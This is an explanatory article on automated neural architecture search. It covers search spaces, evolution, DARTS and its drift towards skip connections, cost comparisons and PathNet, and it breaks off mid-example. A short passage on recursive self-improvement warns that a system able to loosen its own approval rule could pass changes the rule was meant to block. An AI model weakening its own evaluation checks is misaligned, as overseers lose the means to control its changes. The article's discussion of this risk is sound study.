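# Automated choice and modification of neural network architectures

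## Architectures, weights and who does the choosing

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. For example, it can turn the pixel values of a photograph into a label such as "cat", or the words so far in a sentence into a guess at the next one. It works in layers, each of which performs a simple operation on its input and passes the result on. For a given input, the network's output depends on its weights and its architecture. The weights are numbers inside the network (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts automatically. The architecture is the arrangement of operations and connections in which those weights sit. People have mostly designed the architecture before training, using experience and trial and error, but a line of research going back to the late 1980s tries to automate that work.

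### A network with thirteen weights

Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a network as a graph, that is, nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold of its own and puts the total through a function $f$, usually a curved or stepped one:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j - \theta_i\Big)$$

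Suppose a network predicts rain from temperature and humidity. These two inputs feed three "hidden" nodes, which feed one output node. The network has six connections into the hidden nodes, three into the output node, and a threshold for each of these four nodes. Training adjusts the thresholds as well as the connection weights, so the network has thirteen weights in all. At each step, training compares the output with the right answer and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The number and position of the weights stay the same, even after a million steps.

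Changing the architecture changes the places where weights go. Adding a direct connection from humidity to the output raises the number of weights, counting thresholds, from 13 to 14. Adding a fourth hidden node instead raises it to 17, because the node needs two incoming connections, one outgoing connection and a threshold. Adding a second layer of three hidden nodes between the existing ones and the output raises it from 13 to 25. Adding a module of three hidden nodes beside the existing ones also raises it to 25. The module has its own connections to the inputs and the output, and a switch can turn its nodes on or off as a group. The networks with the extra layer and the extra module have the same number of weights but compute different things.

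Training a network for longer can't always make up for an unsuitable architecture, because the weights only select one function from those the architecture can express. Without its hidden nodes, the rain network would be a single output node with three weights, which can only divide its inputs with a straight line. No setting of those weights would make it output 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Two hidden nodes are enough to solve this problem. The distinction between changing the weights and changing the architecture isn't always sharp, since a connection with weight zero has the same effect as no connection. But adding such a connection gives training another weight to adjust, so it can reach networks it could not reach before.

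Wiring alone can matter a good deal in larger networks. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a 15-layer image classifier with an error rate of 5.50%. Removing all its skip connections, which jump over one or more layers, raised the error to 7.97%. Adding every possible skip connection instead gave an error of 5.56%, slightly worse than the original.

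### Training, validation and test data

Anyone comparing architectures needs a score, and the score on the training data is a bad one. A bigger network can usually memorise more of its training examples, accidents included, so that score tends to favour size over usefulness. Researchers therefore hold back some examples, the validation data, and compare the trained candidates on those. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the whole task as one problem inside another:

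$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, the set of candidate architectures, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. For each architecture $a$, training finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that fit the training data best. The search then keeps the architecture whose trained version has the lowest loss on the validation data. This nested search takes a lot of computation because measuring each architecture's validation loss requires a training run.

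Validation scores become less reliable, though, as more architectures are compared on the same data. Zoph and Le used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and split its training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. On 5,000 images, the measured error rate of a network with a true error rate of 5% will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points by chance. Zoph and Le compared 12,800 architectures this way, so the winner's score probably reflected luck as well as quality. Test data are therefore kept separate and play no part in any choice. Zoph and Le computed the test score once, for the network with the best validation score.

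### A short history

Some early work aimed to create programs that rewrite their own way of learning, and some aimed to evolve the structure of networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber pursued the first aim. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he reports that his 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming (breeding programs by variation and selection) to itself, to evolve better ways of evolving. Networks that could run and inspect their own weight-changing rule followed in 1992, and policies that could modify the way they modified themselves followed in 1994. The Gödel machine of 2003 required a proof before each rewrite. Most of this work concerned learning rules and programs, whereas neuroevolution, which breeds networks instead of training them, addressed the wiring of networks. The best-known neuroevolution method is NEAT, introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through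 Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002). It evolves structure and weights together, and it outperformed the best fixed-structure method on a hard control benchmark. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* explains that NEAT starts from networks with no hidden nodes and adds nodes and connections to networks that already work. NEAT is still in use, and *Seq103* (2026) builds on an open-source version of it.

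Architecture search drew little attention until Zoph and Le's 2016 paper. Their controller, a small recurrent network (a type that produces a sequence one item at a time), generated a design layer by layer, choosing a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters from four options each. The system then built and trained that design, and used its validation accuracy as a reward for adjusting the controller's weights. Training ran on 800 graphics processors at once. The best network had a test error of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a comparable hand-made design, a difference of nine images in 10,000. Another hand-made network, which used a parameter-saving technique that the search had not, reached 3.46%. People also made some of the design choices. They picked the two depths at which the winning design could have pooling layers (which shrink the image), and they added 40 filters to every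 layer after the search had finished. The result prompted a surge of research, and White and colleagues counted more than 1,000 papers in two years.

### Four arrangements

Zoph and Le's system uses a separate program to propose network structures and have them trained. Once the program has found a good structure, it is no longer needed. The chosen network never alters its own structure, so "self-modification" is the wrong term. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, borrows the term "non-recursive optimization" from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for cases like this, in which one component optimises another. The controller complicates this slightly because it got better at proposing designs during the search, but its own structure stayed fixed at two layers of 35 units.

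The choosing can also happen inside a single network. All the modules exist from the beginning, and a mechanism selects which to use. This mechanism may be a router (a learned component that sends each input to a few modules) or an evolutionary contest between routes, as in DeepMind's PathNet. The active structure can then differ between tasks, or even between inputs. The name fits somewhat better here because the system itself makes the selection, but it can only rearrange parts that people gave it.

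More recently, language-model agents have begun to edit the code that defines and trains a model. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports on "autoresearch", an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent could change one file, had one measure to improve and had a fixed time for each run. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison" because an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. An agent does have much more freedom than a search that chooses among four filter heights, but the gains didn't necessarily come from new architectures. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) prints edits that an agent made in the same framework. At iteration 14 the agent changed a setting of the optimiser, the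 procedure that updates the weights, from 0.95 to 0.97. At iteration 39 it lengthened the stretches of text in the training data. Only the edit at iteration 27 changed the architecture, by replacing the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range with a simpler kind. Kahn also points out that the agent in Karpathy's experiment was working on a different and much smaller model than itself.

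The evidence for models that restructure themselves is new and comes from the company that did the work. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent examines a network during training and inserts "code layers", short programs it has written to supply what the network fails to learn. In one experiment the agent and the network were the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the model was modifying itself. With a code layer that reads the model's internal states, its accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 64% to 71%.

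### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy separates three levels of self-modification. At the lowest, plain modification, a program changes without getting better, like a computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection. In weak self-improvement, the program tunes itself against a well-understood measure, but its basic method stays the same and the gains shrink. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code and might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. Strong or recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at making the next one, and in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

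Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, put architecture search at the weak level, along with virtually all of today's language models and agents. The DeepSeek result is no reason to move it higher. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and they stress that a better agent is not necessarily a better improver. A seven-point gain on mathematics problems shows only that the model became better at solving them. Showing recursion would require comparing layers designed by the altered model with layers designed by the original.

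Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn. No system in that chain has to edit itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the same idea when it describes agents that build and train models themselves as a future stage. Schmidhuber requires much more. In his definition, the learning procedure must be part of code that can rewrite itself in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only useful changes. Karpathy's experiment meets neither definition, because people had fixed the file, the measure and the time limit, and the small model it produced could not design a successor.

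### Five things a system can change

Levels describe how far a change goes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) instead sorts changes into five kinds, according to which part of a learning system changes. Its main theorem concerns when such changes leave learning possible. The table illustrates the five kinds with the rain network.

| Kind of change | What changes | In the rain network |
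|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The rule or schedule for updating weights | Smaller nudges late in training |
| Representational | The set of functions that the system can express | Temperature times humidity as a third input |
| Architectural | Wiring, routing, depth or width | A second layer of hidden nodes |
| Substrate | The computing machinery and its memory | A move to a device with very little memory |
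| Metacognitive | The rule that selects and approves changes | A minimum validation gain before any change counts |

The table leaves out ordinary training because it only changes the weights within a fixed structure. The architectural and representational rows overlap, as Wang and colleagues accept, because in their analysis an architecture matters only through the functions it makes available. The distinction is still useful in practice. Tuning the learning rate (the size of each weight update) leaves those functions unchanged, while tuning depth or width changes them, although engineers often do both in the same sweep and call all of it hyperparameter tuning. In writing about agents, "architecture" often refers to something other than the neural network. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, uses "architecture self-evolution" for changes to an agent's workflow and to the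 software around the model, and covers changes to the weights under a separate heading.

People have been slowest to give up control of the approval rule. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator, typically with people auditing the results. Caution is justified because a system free to loosen its own approval rule could let through the changes the rule was meant to stop. Wang and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the rule stays fixed or every edit to it preserves the same limits.

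## Setting up and running an architecture search

People also make most of the decisions about how an architecture search runs. They choose which designs it can propose (the search space), how it picks the next design to try (the search method), and how it estimates a design's quality without fully training it. *HERCULES* (2026), which covers searching for networks that suit limited hardware, still divides the field this way and calls full training of the candidates computationally infeasible. The three decisions depend on each other. A method that does well in a small, tidy space can do badly in a large one, and some low-compute estimates only work in spaces of a particular form.

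### The search space

The most direct option treats the whole network as one graph and leaves every operation and connection open. White and colleagues give the example of NASBOT, which allows any arrangement of pooling layers, fully connected layers and convolutions (small filters that slide across an image), up to a depth of 25. Such a space can contain designs that nobody has thought of, but it is very slow to search, so researchers exclude parts of it in advance. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes two such restrictions, one excluding networks that begin with pooling and the other restricting fully connected layers at high resolution, because these networks either perform poorly or need a lot of computation. A chain-structured space is more restrictive still. It fixes the wiring as a single line of layers, usually copied from a successful hand-made network. For a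 language model, the search might then set only the number of layers, their width and a few similar quantities. This is quick, but the search can't find any other wiring.

Repeated-cell spaces are the most popular search spaces. Hand-made image networks often repeat one block many times, so the search designs a small block, called a cell, and people decide how many copies to stack. The NASNet space, which became the model for later ones, has a "normal" cell that preserves the size of the image and a "reduction" cell that halves it. It contains about $10^{35}$ designs. A cell found on small photographs usually also works on larger ones if people stack more copies and widen them, which avoids running the search on the larger photographs, where it would take more computation.

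Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, built a cell space with only 81 designs. Each cell has one internal node, connected to the outputs of the two previous cells. Each of these two connections carries one of three operations: a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 max pooling, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The normal cell and the reduction cell can each take 3 × 3 = 9 forms, which makes 9 × 9 = 81 designs. The researchers trained all 81, so they knew which was best before they tested any search method. Adding a second internal node to each cell, fed by both inputs and the first node, would raise the total number of connections in the two cells from four to ten and the number of designs to $3^{10}$ = 59,049.

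In a cell space, all normal cells are identical, so the early part of a network can't have a different structure from the late part. The outer skeleton is also fixed. The list of operations matters even more. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) point out in *einspace* that the well-known DARTS space consists mostly of convolutions. No search there could find a transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to White and colleagues, the $10^{18}$ designs in that space also perform rather similarly, so a clever search has little to gain over random sampling.

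Hierarchical spaces have several levels. The search combines operations into small patterns, small patterns into larger ones, and those into a network. The simplest version adds the number and width of the stages to an ordinary cell search. The extra levels allow more varied designs but make the program more complicated. Most of these spaces have still stayed within one family, either convolutional networks or transformers.

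Grammar-based spaces, which *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) proposed, generate designs from replacement rules, much as a grammar generates sentences. In einspace, a module can turn into any of the following:

- two modules in a row;
- a branching, which splits or copies the input, processes each branch and merges the results;
- a routing, which reshapes the input, processes it and reshapes it again;
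- a single computation, such as a linear layer or a normalisation.

To build a convolution with a skip connection, the branching rule copies the input. One copy passes through unchanged. The other goes through a routing that cuts the image into patches, applies a linear layer to each patch and puts the results back in place, which amounts to a convolution. A normalisation and a simple nonlinear function follow, and then the branching rule adds the two copies together. With matrix multiplication as the merging step, the same rules produce the attention mechanism of a transformer. Because rules can call themselves, a derivation could go on forever, so Ericsson and colleagues gave the "single computation" rule, which ends a branch of the derivation, a probability of 0.32. Below about 0.31, each unfinished module would on average produce at least one more.

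Even einspace can't express recurrent computation, in which a network applies the same step repeatedly while carrying a memory forward. It therefore excludes older recurrent networks and newer designs such as Mamba.

### Choosing the next design

Random search draws designs at random, trains them and keeps the best. The best of $k$ designs should rank in the top $100/k$ per cent of the space, so 100 draws should yield one in the top 1%. That is good enough in spaces where most designs are decent. On eight varied tasks, random search in the DARTS space averaged 80.4% accuracy, against 80.3% for PC-DARTS, a more elaborate method in the same space. Random search in einspace averaged only 59.8%, because most designs there are bad.

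A controller can be trained by reinforcement learning to sample better designs as the search proceeds. Zoph and Le's controller, for example, assigns a probability to every option at every step. After each network is trained, an update raises the probability of choices in high-scoring designs and lowers it for choices in low-scoring ones. Each trained network yields only one reward for dozens of choices, so identifying which choices helped takes thousands of networks.

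Evolution does without a controller. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used the following procedure in the NASNet space:

1. Create 100 random designs, train each one briefly and record its validation accuracy. These are the population.
2. Draw 25 designs at random from the population, allowing repeats, and take the most accurate as the parent.
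3. Copy the parent and make one random change. The change either replaces one operation with another or moves the start of one connection. Occasionally, the copy stays as it is.
4. Train the copy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest design, even if it is the best.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has trained 20,000 designs, and return the most accurate one ever seen.

The sample size in step 2 controls how greedy the search is. With 25 draws from 100, the current best design becomes the parent in about 22% of rounds. With one draw, the choice of parent would be random. Step 5 distinguishes regularized evolution from older versions, which removed the worst design in the sample. Every design leaves the population after 100 rounds, so a network that scored well through a lucky training run can't produce offspring indefinitely. Its line survives only if its offspring also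 score well when trained from scratch.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search five times each on the same code and hardware. Evolution was ahead at first. By 20,000 designs the controller had caught up in accuracy, though its networks needed more computation to run, and both methods beat random search. Reinforcement learning has since become less common, while evolution has remained common. In einspace, with about 1,000 designs per task, evolution that started from random designs averaged 63.7%, four points above random search.

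Bayesian optimisation also reduces the number of training runs a search needs. It fits a statistical model to the designs trained so far, uses the model to predict the accuracy of untrained ones, and picks the next design to train. This may be one with a high predicted accuracy or one whose prediction is very uncertain. Architectures are graphs, which standard models of this type handle poorly, so the method depends heavily on how researchers convert an architecture into numbers.

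### Differentiable search

All these methods treat training as a sealed box that takes in a design and returns a score. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, opened the box. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which depends on tiny changes to the weights. A choice between a convolution and a skip connection doesn't allow tiny changes, since nothing lies between them. DARTS creates something in between by running all the candidate operations on a connection at once and mixing their outputs:

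$$m(x) = p_1\, o_1(x) + \dots + p_K\, o_K(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the connection, $m(x)$ is the mixture the connection passes on, and $o_1$ to $o_K$ are the candidate operations. Each operation has an adjustable number $\alpha$ on each connection. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns the $\alpha$ values into positive shares $p$ that add up to 1.

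Suppose a connection has three candidate operations, with $\alpha$ values of 1.0 for a convolution, 0.5 for a skip connection and 0 for pooling. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, and dividing each by the total of 5.37 gives shares of 51%, 31% and 19%, after rounding. If the operations output 4, 2 and 1 for some input, the connection passes on their weighted average, which is about 2.83 using the unrounded shares. Raising an operation's $\alpha$ moves this average towards that operation's output. If a slightly larger average would reduce the validation error, the next update raises $\alpha$ for the convolution, whose output is above the average, and lowers it for the other two.

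The $\alpha$ values and the ordinary weights $w$ have separate goals. The weights minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ for the current $\alpha$, and the $\alpha$ values minimise the validation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ that the trained weights then give. This is the nested problem from the previous section, with the continuous $\alpha$ in place of a discrete design. Solving it exactly would mean training the network to the end before every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead takes a single training step as a stand-in for the finished training, and updates $\alpha$ along the gradient

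$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the size of that step. The search alternates between this update, on validation data, and an ordinary weight update on training data. Setting $\xi$ to zero is cheaper but ignores the effect of the architecture on the weights, and in the experiments it gave a CIFAR-10 test error of 3.00% instead of 2.76%.

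Keeping the two kinds of data apart was important. When Liu and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ and $w$ together on all the data, the error rose to 3.56% in one version and 4.16% in another, both worse than random search's 3.29%. The $\alpha$ values had probably started to fit chance patterns in the training examples, as weights do.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the rest, stacks more copies of the cell and trains the result from scratch. The deletion produces a network that DARTS never tested during the search. In the example above, only the convolution remains, and the output of the connection jumps from 2.83 to 4.

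### Estimating quality without full training

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train each candidate for less time, on less data, or at a smaller size. Real and colleagues trained small networks for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) during the search, then enlarged the best 20 and trained them for 600 epochs.

Early stopping gives more training to designs that perform better early on. Successive halving, for example, could train 64 designs for one epoch, drop the worse half, continue the other 32 up to two epochs, halve again, and so on until one design reaches 64 epochs. This takes 256 epochs in total, compared with 4,096 for training all 64 designs fully. However, an early cut can remove a design that learns slowly at first but would end up best. A variant, Hyperband, repeats the procedure with different minimum training times to guard against this.

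A supernet is one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, so the candidates don't need separate training runs. With ten positions and four possible operations at each, the supernet stores 40 operations but contains $4^{10}$, or about a million, paths that use one operation per position. Adding a fifth option at each position adds ten operations and raises the number of paths to almost ten million. One common training method picks a random path at each step and updates only the weights on it. The search can then score any candidate in moments using its weights from the supernet. DARTS also trains a supernet, but it mixes all the operations at each position instead of picking one. It must therefore hold them all in memory at once, and needs more memory as the number of options grows.

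The most extreme saving is to skip training entirely and score each untrained design. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* started this line of work. One later score, synflow, multiplies the sizes of the initial random weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products, without using any data. Such scores often take less than five seconds per design, but they are hard to trust. Some favour larger networks or wider layers, and White and colleagues report that counting a network's weights is competitive with the leading scores. The scores work better as one of several signals than on their own.

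### When the cheap estimate picks the wrong winner

A search only needs an estimate to put designs in the right order. An estimate that is 15 points too low for every candidate does no harm. Researchers therefore judge estimates by rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the gaps. Here are five invented designs:

| Design | Accuracy after 10 epochs | Accuracy after full training |
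|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94.6% |
| B | 78% | 94.1% |
| C | 83% | 93.2% |
| D | 74% | 92.5% |
| E | 70% | 91.0% |

Five designs form ten pairs. The short run orders eight of the pairs correctly and gets two wrong, because it places C above both A and B. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

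A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no overall relation, and −1 means exact reversal. The estimate is clearly informative here, yet it selects C, which learns fast but ends up 1.4 points below the best design. Another estimate might order the designs A, B, E, C, D, which also gets two pairs wrong and has the same correlation of 0.6, but picks the right winner. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the errors are at the top of the list, where they matter most. The usual safeguard is to train several leading candidates fully. In the table, training just the top two, C and A, would be enough to find A.

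Supernets depend on this ordering more than other methods do. Their sub-networks share weights, and a setting that suits one may not suit another. Studies disagree about how closely a supernet's ranking of architectures matches the ranking from training each one separately. The match varies with the search space, the training method and the data, and is hard to predict for a new case.

### Why DARTS drifts towards skip connections

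Zela and colleagues ran DARTS in four simplified search spaces on three image datasets, and it chose poor cells in all twelve cases. In the first three spaces, it chose skip connections for almost every position. In the fourth, the only alternative to a convolution was an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and DARTS chose that operation for five of the eight positions in the normal cell.

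In the 81-design space, DARTS came close to the best design during the search, but around epoch 40 the designs it favoured started getting worse. The supernet's validation error kept falling and then levelled off, so someone watching only that error would have thought the search was going well.

One cause is that an operation's share reflects how useful it is within the mixture during training. A skip connection has no weights to learn, so it is useful from the first step, while a convolution starts with random weights. Skip connections also help the training signal reach the early layers of a deep network, where it would otherwise fade. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) shows mathematically that, in a simplified setting, giving skip connections a larger share lowers the expected loss during the search. Their advantage can then grow, because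 a convolution's learning signal is multiplied by its share of the mixture, so a convolution that loses share also learns more slowly. But a final network whose connections are mostly skips has few weights and performs badly when trained alone.

Two experiments support this account. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) used a deeper supernet, where a fading signal should matter more, and DARTS selected skip connections for up to all 16 positions. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found that test error rose with the percentage of skip connections across repeated runs. The noise operation is harder to explain this way, since noise carries no signal.

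Zela and colleagues offer an explanation for both cases. They measured how sharply the validation loss curves as the $\alpha$ values change. If the search settles where the curvature is high, deleting the weaker operations raises the loss much more than it would in a flatter region. Across 24 designs from one of the spaces, curvature and test error had a correlation of 0.87.

Their main repair monitors the curvature and stops the search when it has grown by more than a third in five epochs, returning the design from before the rise. Average test errors on CIFAR-10, over three runs, changed as follows:

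| Options on each connection | DARTS | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

The third improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, but the others are substantial. Stronger regularization, which helps keep the weights from fitting the training data too closely, also helped.

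Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *DARTS-* that a stopping rule doesn't address the cause of the problem and can discard good designs if its threshold is badly set. They add a separate skip connection beside each mixture to supply the training benefit, so that the one inside the mixture competes with the other operations without that advantage. FairDARTS drops the softmax, so raising one operation's weight no longer lowers the others'. DARTS-PT leaves the inflated shares in place but doesn't use them for the final choice. Instead, it removes operations one at a time from the trained supernet and keeps those whose removal hurts accuracy most. The bluntest repair, in *Adaptive Channel Allocation*, takes skip connections out of the search and puts them back by hand, which gives up part of the automation.

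### The landmark results and their cost

Between 2016 and 2018, the computation needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand. Zoph and Le's original search ran on 800 graphics processors for two weeks according to White and colleagues, or 28 days according to *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, so it took between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one processor running for one day). Liu and colleagues collected the later results. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its column covers networks small enough for a phone.

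| Design | How people found it | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | By hand | 3.46% | – | – |
| ShuffleNet | By hand | – | 26.3% | – |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 26.0% | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Regularized evolution | 2.55% | 26.0% | 3,150 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with a supernet | 2.89% | – | 0.5 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 2.76% | 26.7% | 4 |
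| Best of 24 random designs | Random search | 3.29% | – | 4 |

The savings in computation are much larger than the differences in accuracy. NASNet-A and DARTS differ by 0.11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or 11 of the 10,000 test images. When Liu and colleagues retrained NASNet-A with their own settings, its error was 2.83%, slightly worse than DARTS. The comparison with DenseNet-BC favors the searched networks, because all of those in the table used cutout, a training technique that blanks out patches of the images. Without cutout, the related AmoebaNet-A had an error of 3.34%, only 0.12 points below DenseNet-BC, though it had about an eighth as many weights. On ImageNet, the DARTS network did slightly worse than the hand-designed ShuffleNet.

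Real and colleagues enlarged AmoebaNet-A until it filled the available memory. It reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time, and they describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-made ones. The search had used only small networks and the CIFAR-10 dataset, so people chose the final size.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't settled on one method. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the DARTS mixture and its alternating updates as the standard form of differentiable search. Researchers also still use supernets for specialised tasks, such as classifying images of diseased tissue in *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025).

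Much of the newer work is on estimating how well an architecture will perform. Qin, Auras and Cohen (2025), in *ONNX-Net*, call the computation needed for evaluation the bottleneck of the field. They collected 650,000 architecture-accuracy pairs, using measured accuracies, and trained a model to predict accuracy from a text description of the network. Earlier predictors worked in only one search space, whereas a text description can cover any layer type. Other researchers avoid training by looking up finished results in tables. *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) describes such tables as a way to compare search methods with almost no computation. They don't help with a new task, though, because somebody has to train all the networks in the table first.

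*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of search methods. A language model wrote the search spaces, and three conventional methods then searched the same spaces on six tasks. Regularized evolution, the paper's default method, had the lowest error on three tasks. Random search had the lowest on the other three, tying with GDAS, a descendant of DARTS, on one of them. GDAS was close behind on most tasks but failed badly on two. On CIFARTile, where the task is to count the different classes in a grid of four photographs, its error was 75.6%, no better than guessing among the four possible answers, while evolution's was 8.5%. Nobody had tuned GDAS for these spaces, so the result is better evidence of its fragility than of its best performance.

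Jeong and colleagues conclude that the search space matters more than the search method. Random search over 160 designs in their space reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile, compared with 69.1% for 1,000 random designs in einspace. Part of this gap comes from training, because their networks trained for 300 epochs on this task and the einspace networks for 64. When they retrained their evolved CIFARTile network with the einspace settings, its error rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. That is still less than half the 37.2% error of the best einspace design, so their conclusion holds.

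### Small and large budgets

With a few GPU-days, a narrow space around a design that already works is the safer choice, since even random draws from it will be decent, but it rules out finding a new kind of network. A supernet makes the most of a small budget if it fits in memory. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, four GPU-days were enough for either four DARTS searches or 24 briefly trained random designs, and DARTS did better by half a percentage point in the space they had developed it for. Plain DARTS is risky in other spaces, so it is best to include one of the repairs, count the skip connections in the result and train a few random designs for comparison. Scores computed without training are useful for discarding obviously bad candidates, but a small budget should still leave room to train several finalists fully.

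Evolution with short training runs is a better choice with a larger budget. Each candidate trains separately, so the work is easy to spread over many machines and one bad run has little effect on the search. Evolution can also include any measurement in the score, such as the delay on an actual phone, which DARTS can't optimise directly because it has no gradient. However, evolution can take a lot of compute. On ten tasks, the evolutionary stage of Jeong and colleagues' method took between 5 and 399 GPU-hours per task. GAEA, an improved relative of DARTS, took between 0.5 and 140, on a different type of processor.

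More computation also makes wider search spaces practical, but only to a degree. After 1,000 designs per task, evolution from random starting architectures in einspace was still well below the 72.6% average of ResNet18, a standard hand-designed network. When Ericsson and colleagues started the search from ResNet18 instead, 500 designs were enough to reach 78.2%, and the search improved on ResNet18 in all eight tasks. Starting from nothing is practical only with the very largest amounts of computation. AutoML-Zero, which builds networks from basic mathematical operations, needed several thousand processors for days to rediscover components as simple as a linear layer.

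## PathNet: evolving paths through a shared set of modules

The searches in the previous section handle one task at a time. When the task changes, the search starts again and the weights it trained are discarded. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017), from Google DeepMind, trains one large network on several tasks in turn and evolves a path through its modules for each task. After each task, it freezes the weights of the modules on the best path so that later tasks can reuse them. The long-term aim was a giant network that many users could train without damaging each other's results. The experiments were far smaller, with at most two tasks in a row.

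### Modules, paths and codes

A PathNet has $L$ layers with $M$ modules in each. A module is a small network, either a few convolutional filters or a fully connected layer, followed by a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Only some modules in each layer are active at a time, at most $N$ of them (usually three or four). All active modules in a layer receive the same input, and PathNet adds up their outputs before passing them on:

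$$h_l = \sum_{m \in A_l} f_{l,m}(h_{l-1})$$

Here $A_l$ is the set of active modules in layer $l$, $f_{l,m}$ is the function that module $m$ computes, and $h_l$ is the sum that goes to the next layer. The sum has the same number of values however many modules are active, so any combination of modules fits together. Each task has its own output layer after the last shared layer. A path is the full list of active modules, and training on a path changes only the weights of those modules and of the task's output layer. Adding modules to the network therefore doesn't add computation to a training step.

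In the digit-recognition experiments, the network had three layers of ten modules, and a path could use up to three modules per layer. Each path's code was nine numbers from 1 to 10, three for each layer. There are $10^9$ codes but far fewer paths, because the order of the numbers within a layer makes no difference and a repeated number counts once. Each layer allows 10 choices of one module, 45 of two and 120 of three, for a total of 175, so three layers give $175^3$, or about 5.4 million, distinct paths. All of them share the same 30 modules, much as the candidates in a supernet share weights.

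### One tournament

The search begins with a population of 64 random codes. Suppose that the first task is to tell 5s from 6s, and that PathNet has drawn two paths at random from the population. The codes and scores here are invented:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Correct out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2, 5, 9 | 1, 4, 4 | 3, 7, 10 | 640 |
| Path B | 5, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 6 | 600 |
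| Replacement for B | 2, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 4 | 3, 7, 10 | – |

PathNet trains path A on 50 batches of 16 images, counting the correct answers during training, then does the same with path B. Path A has the higher score, so a copy of its code replaces B's. Each of the nine numbers in the copy has a one-in-nine chance of mutating, which means adding a random whole number between −2 and 2. Here the 9 in layer 1 becomes a 10. On average one number mutates per copy, though about 35% of copies have no mutations. The next tournament draws two more paths.

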